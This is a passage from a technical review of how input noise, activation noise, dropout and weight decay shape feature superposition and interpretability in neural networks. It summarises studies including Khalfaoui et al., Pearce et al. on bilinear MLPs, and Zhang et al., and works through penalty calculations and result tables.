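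Measurements in a deeper network do not show copying as the main effect. Poole and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons. It made 154 test errors without noise, 110 with dropout, 92 with noise whose variance grew with the activation and 85 with Gaussian noise of fixed size. All three kinds of noise made the activations sparser and less correlated, and spread their variation over more directions. Copying would have made the activations more correlated. But all the noisy networks had noise on both their inputs and their hidden layers, so the comparison does not show whether the input noise or the hidden-layer noise reduced the correlations.

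Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019), in *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*, separated the layers. They trained digit classifiers with noise on one layer at a time and found that independent noise, including dropout, did not always reduce the correlations between neurons. Their alternative gives correlated noise to neurons whose activations are correlated. For a linear output, the penalty is

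```
λ · Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ·Σ′ᵢⱼ·wᵢ·wⱼ
```

where λ is the strength of the noise, C is the covariance of the activations, Σ′ is the covariance of the noise and the w's are outgoing weights. Take two identical neurons whose activations have variance 1, with outgoing weights of 1/2 each. Independent noise gives λ·(1/4 + 1/4) = λ/2, so copying still halves the penalty. If the noise has the same covariance as the activations, the cross terms add another λ/2 and the total is λ, the same as for a single neuron with a weight of 1. The copies no longer average anything out, because the noise pushes them in the same direction.

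The experiments fit this calculation. Correlated noise reduced the correlations between neurons in the layer that received it, and produced sparser activations than dropout did. With 1,024 neurons in the first layer, accuracy was 98.1% with correlated noise, 97.6% with independent noise and 96.2% with no noise. Whether neurons duplicate each other therefore depends on the correlations in the noise as well as its strength. When neurons are less correlated, two of them are less likely to represent the same feature, though each may still represent several.

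### Noise and decay in a bilinear network

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared input noise, activation noise, weight decay and dropout in one kind of network. A bilinear layer has no ReLU or tanh. It multiplies the input by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and an exact rearrangement turns it into

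```
score for a digit = λ₁·(v₁·x)² + λ₂·(v₂·x)² + …
```

Each v is an eigenvector, a pattern that a person can view as an image, and its eigenvalue λ is the weight on that pattern in the network. A person can therefore read features from the weights without running the network on data. In networks trained on handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues mattered, and the leading patterns looked like strokes or whole digits.

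Without regularization, some patterns focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The pressures changed the patterns as follows:

| Pressure | Patterns (eigenvectors) | Weights on them (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the inputs | Cleaner and more like digits, the largest effect of any technique tried | More patterns matter |
| Gaussian noise on the activations | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
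| Weight decay | Nearly unchanged | Fewer patterns matter |
| Dropout | Little effect, with overfitting even at rates above 0.5 | Little effect |

Pearce and colleagues estimate how many patterns matter with (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ², where the λ are eigenvalues. One eigenvalue of 1 and twenty of 0.1 give 7.5, and removing the twenty small ones lowers it to 1. The main text says that more input noise reduces this number, but the measurements in the appendix show an increase.

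The type of input noise also mattered. Turning random pixels black or white gave lower accuracy and less readable patterns than Gaussian noise, and smooth patches of noise did not fix the overfitting at all.

Input noise makes each pattern easier to recognise, and weight decay leaves fewer patterns to examine. However, input noise left the logic-gate networks with more valid interpretations in total, so clearer features do not guarantee fewer explanations. The patterns are not neurons, and Pearce and colleagues caution that a pattern may still have more than one meaning.

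Pearce and colleagues suggest that activation noise may have had no effect because their models are shallow. The first row of the table from Poole and colleagues supports this explanation, since that row applies when only a linear output layer follows. In a deeper network, the noise would pass through further nonlinear layers, where it could affect which features form. Pearce and colleagues expect that dropout might matter more in larger models or in models short of capacity.

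### Weight decay and rare features

Weight decay removed weak patterns and left strong ones nearly intact. A small model of superposition behaves in much the same way. Suppose a network stores a feature with weight w and reads it back with the same weight, so that its estimate of x is w²·x. If the feature is present with probability p and interference is small enough to ignore, the loss with decay of strength λ is

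```
(p/3)·(1 − w²)² + λ·w²
```

The minimum is at w² = 1 - 3λ/(2p) when λ is less than 2p/3, and at w = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.01, the network keeps a feature at 85% of its strength if it appears in 10% of inputs, and drops any feature that appears in fewer than 1.5%. The limit on λ has the same form as the earlier limit on s² for a noisy shared neuron.

Decay therefore controls the amount of superposition by controlling how many features the network stores, but it does not determine which neurons store them. Two features with weights of +1 and -1 incur the same penalty whether they sit on one neuron or on two, so decay alone does not favor separating them. Rotations that mix the features across neurons also leave the penalty unchanged, because they preserve the sum of squared weights.

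### Do single-meaning features resist noise better?

If monosemantic features are more robust, we might expect training with noise to produce them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether such features are more robust. They trained image encoders without labels and obtained monosemantic features either by constraining the encoder's outputs to be non-negative during training or by applying a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them, with some of the labels replaced by wrong ones.

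| Features (100 classes of photographs) | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 48.1% |

The monosemantic features also held up better when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the test images. For each neuron, they measured what share of the images that activated it came from the most common class among them. Correct classifications tended to rely on neurons with a higher share.

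These results don't show that noise creates monosemantic features. The researchers produced those features by design, and they froze the encoder before introducing the wrong labels, so the noise could not have changed it. In another experiment, they trained the encoder on wrong labels too, and constraining its outputs to be non-negative again improved accuracy, by up to 11.9 percentage points. But the constraint, not the noise, kept the features separate in that experiment. A network without the constraint could respond to noise by copying features, dropping them or making its signals larger.

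Their theoretical example compares the shared neuron above, x₁ - x₂, with a neuron that stores only x₁, on the task of telling which of the two features is larger. With correct labels, the shared neuron separates the two answers better because it holds information about both features. When at least a quarter but fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the neuron that stores only x₁ separates them at least as well. In a larger simulation with 40 features and 20 neurons, the monosemantic network was also more accurate under noise, but it stored only 20 of the features.
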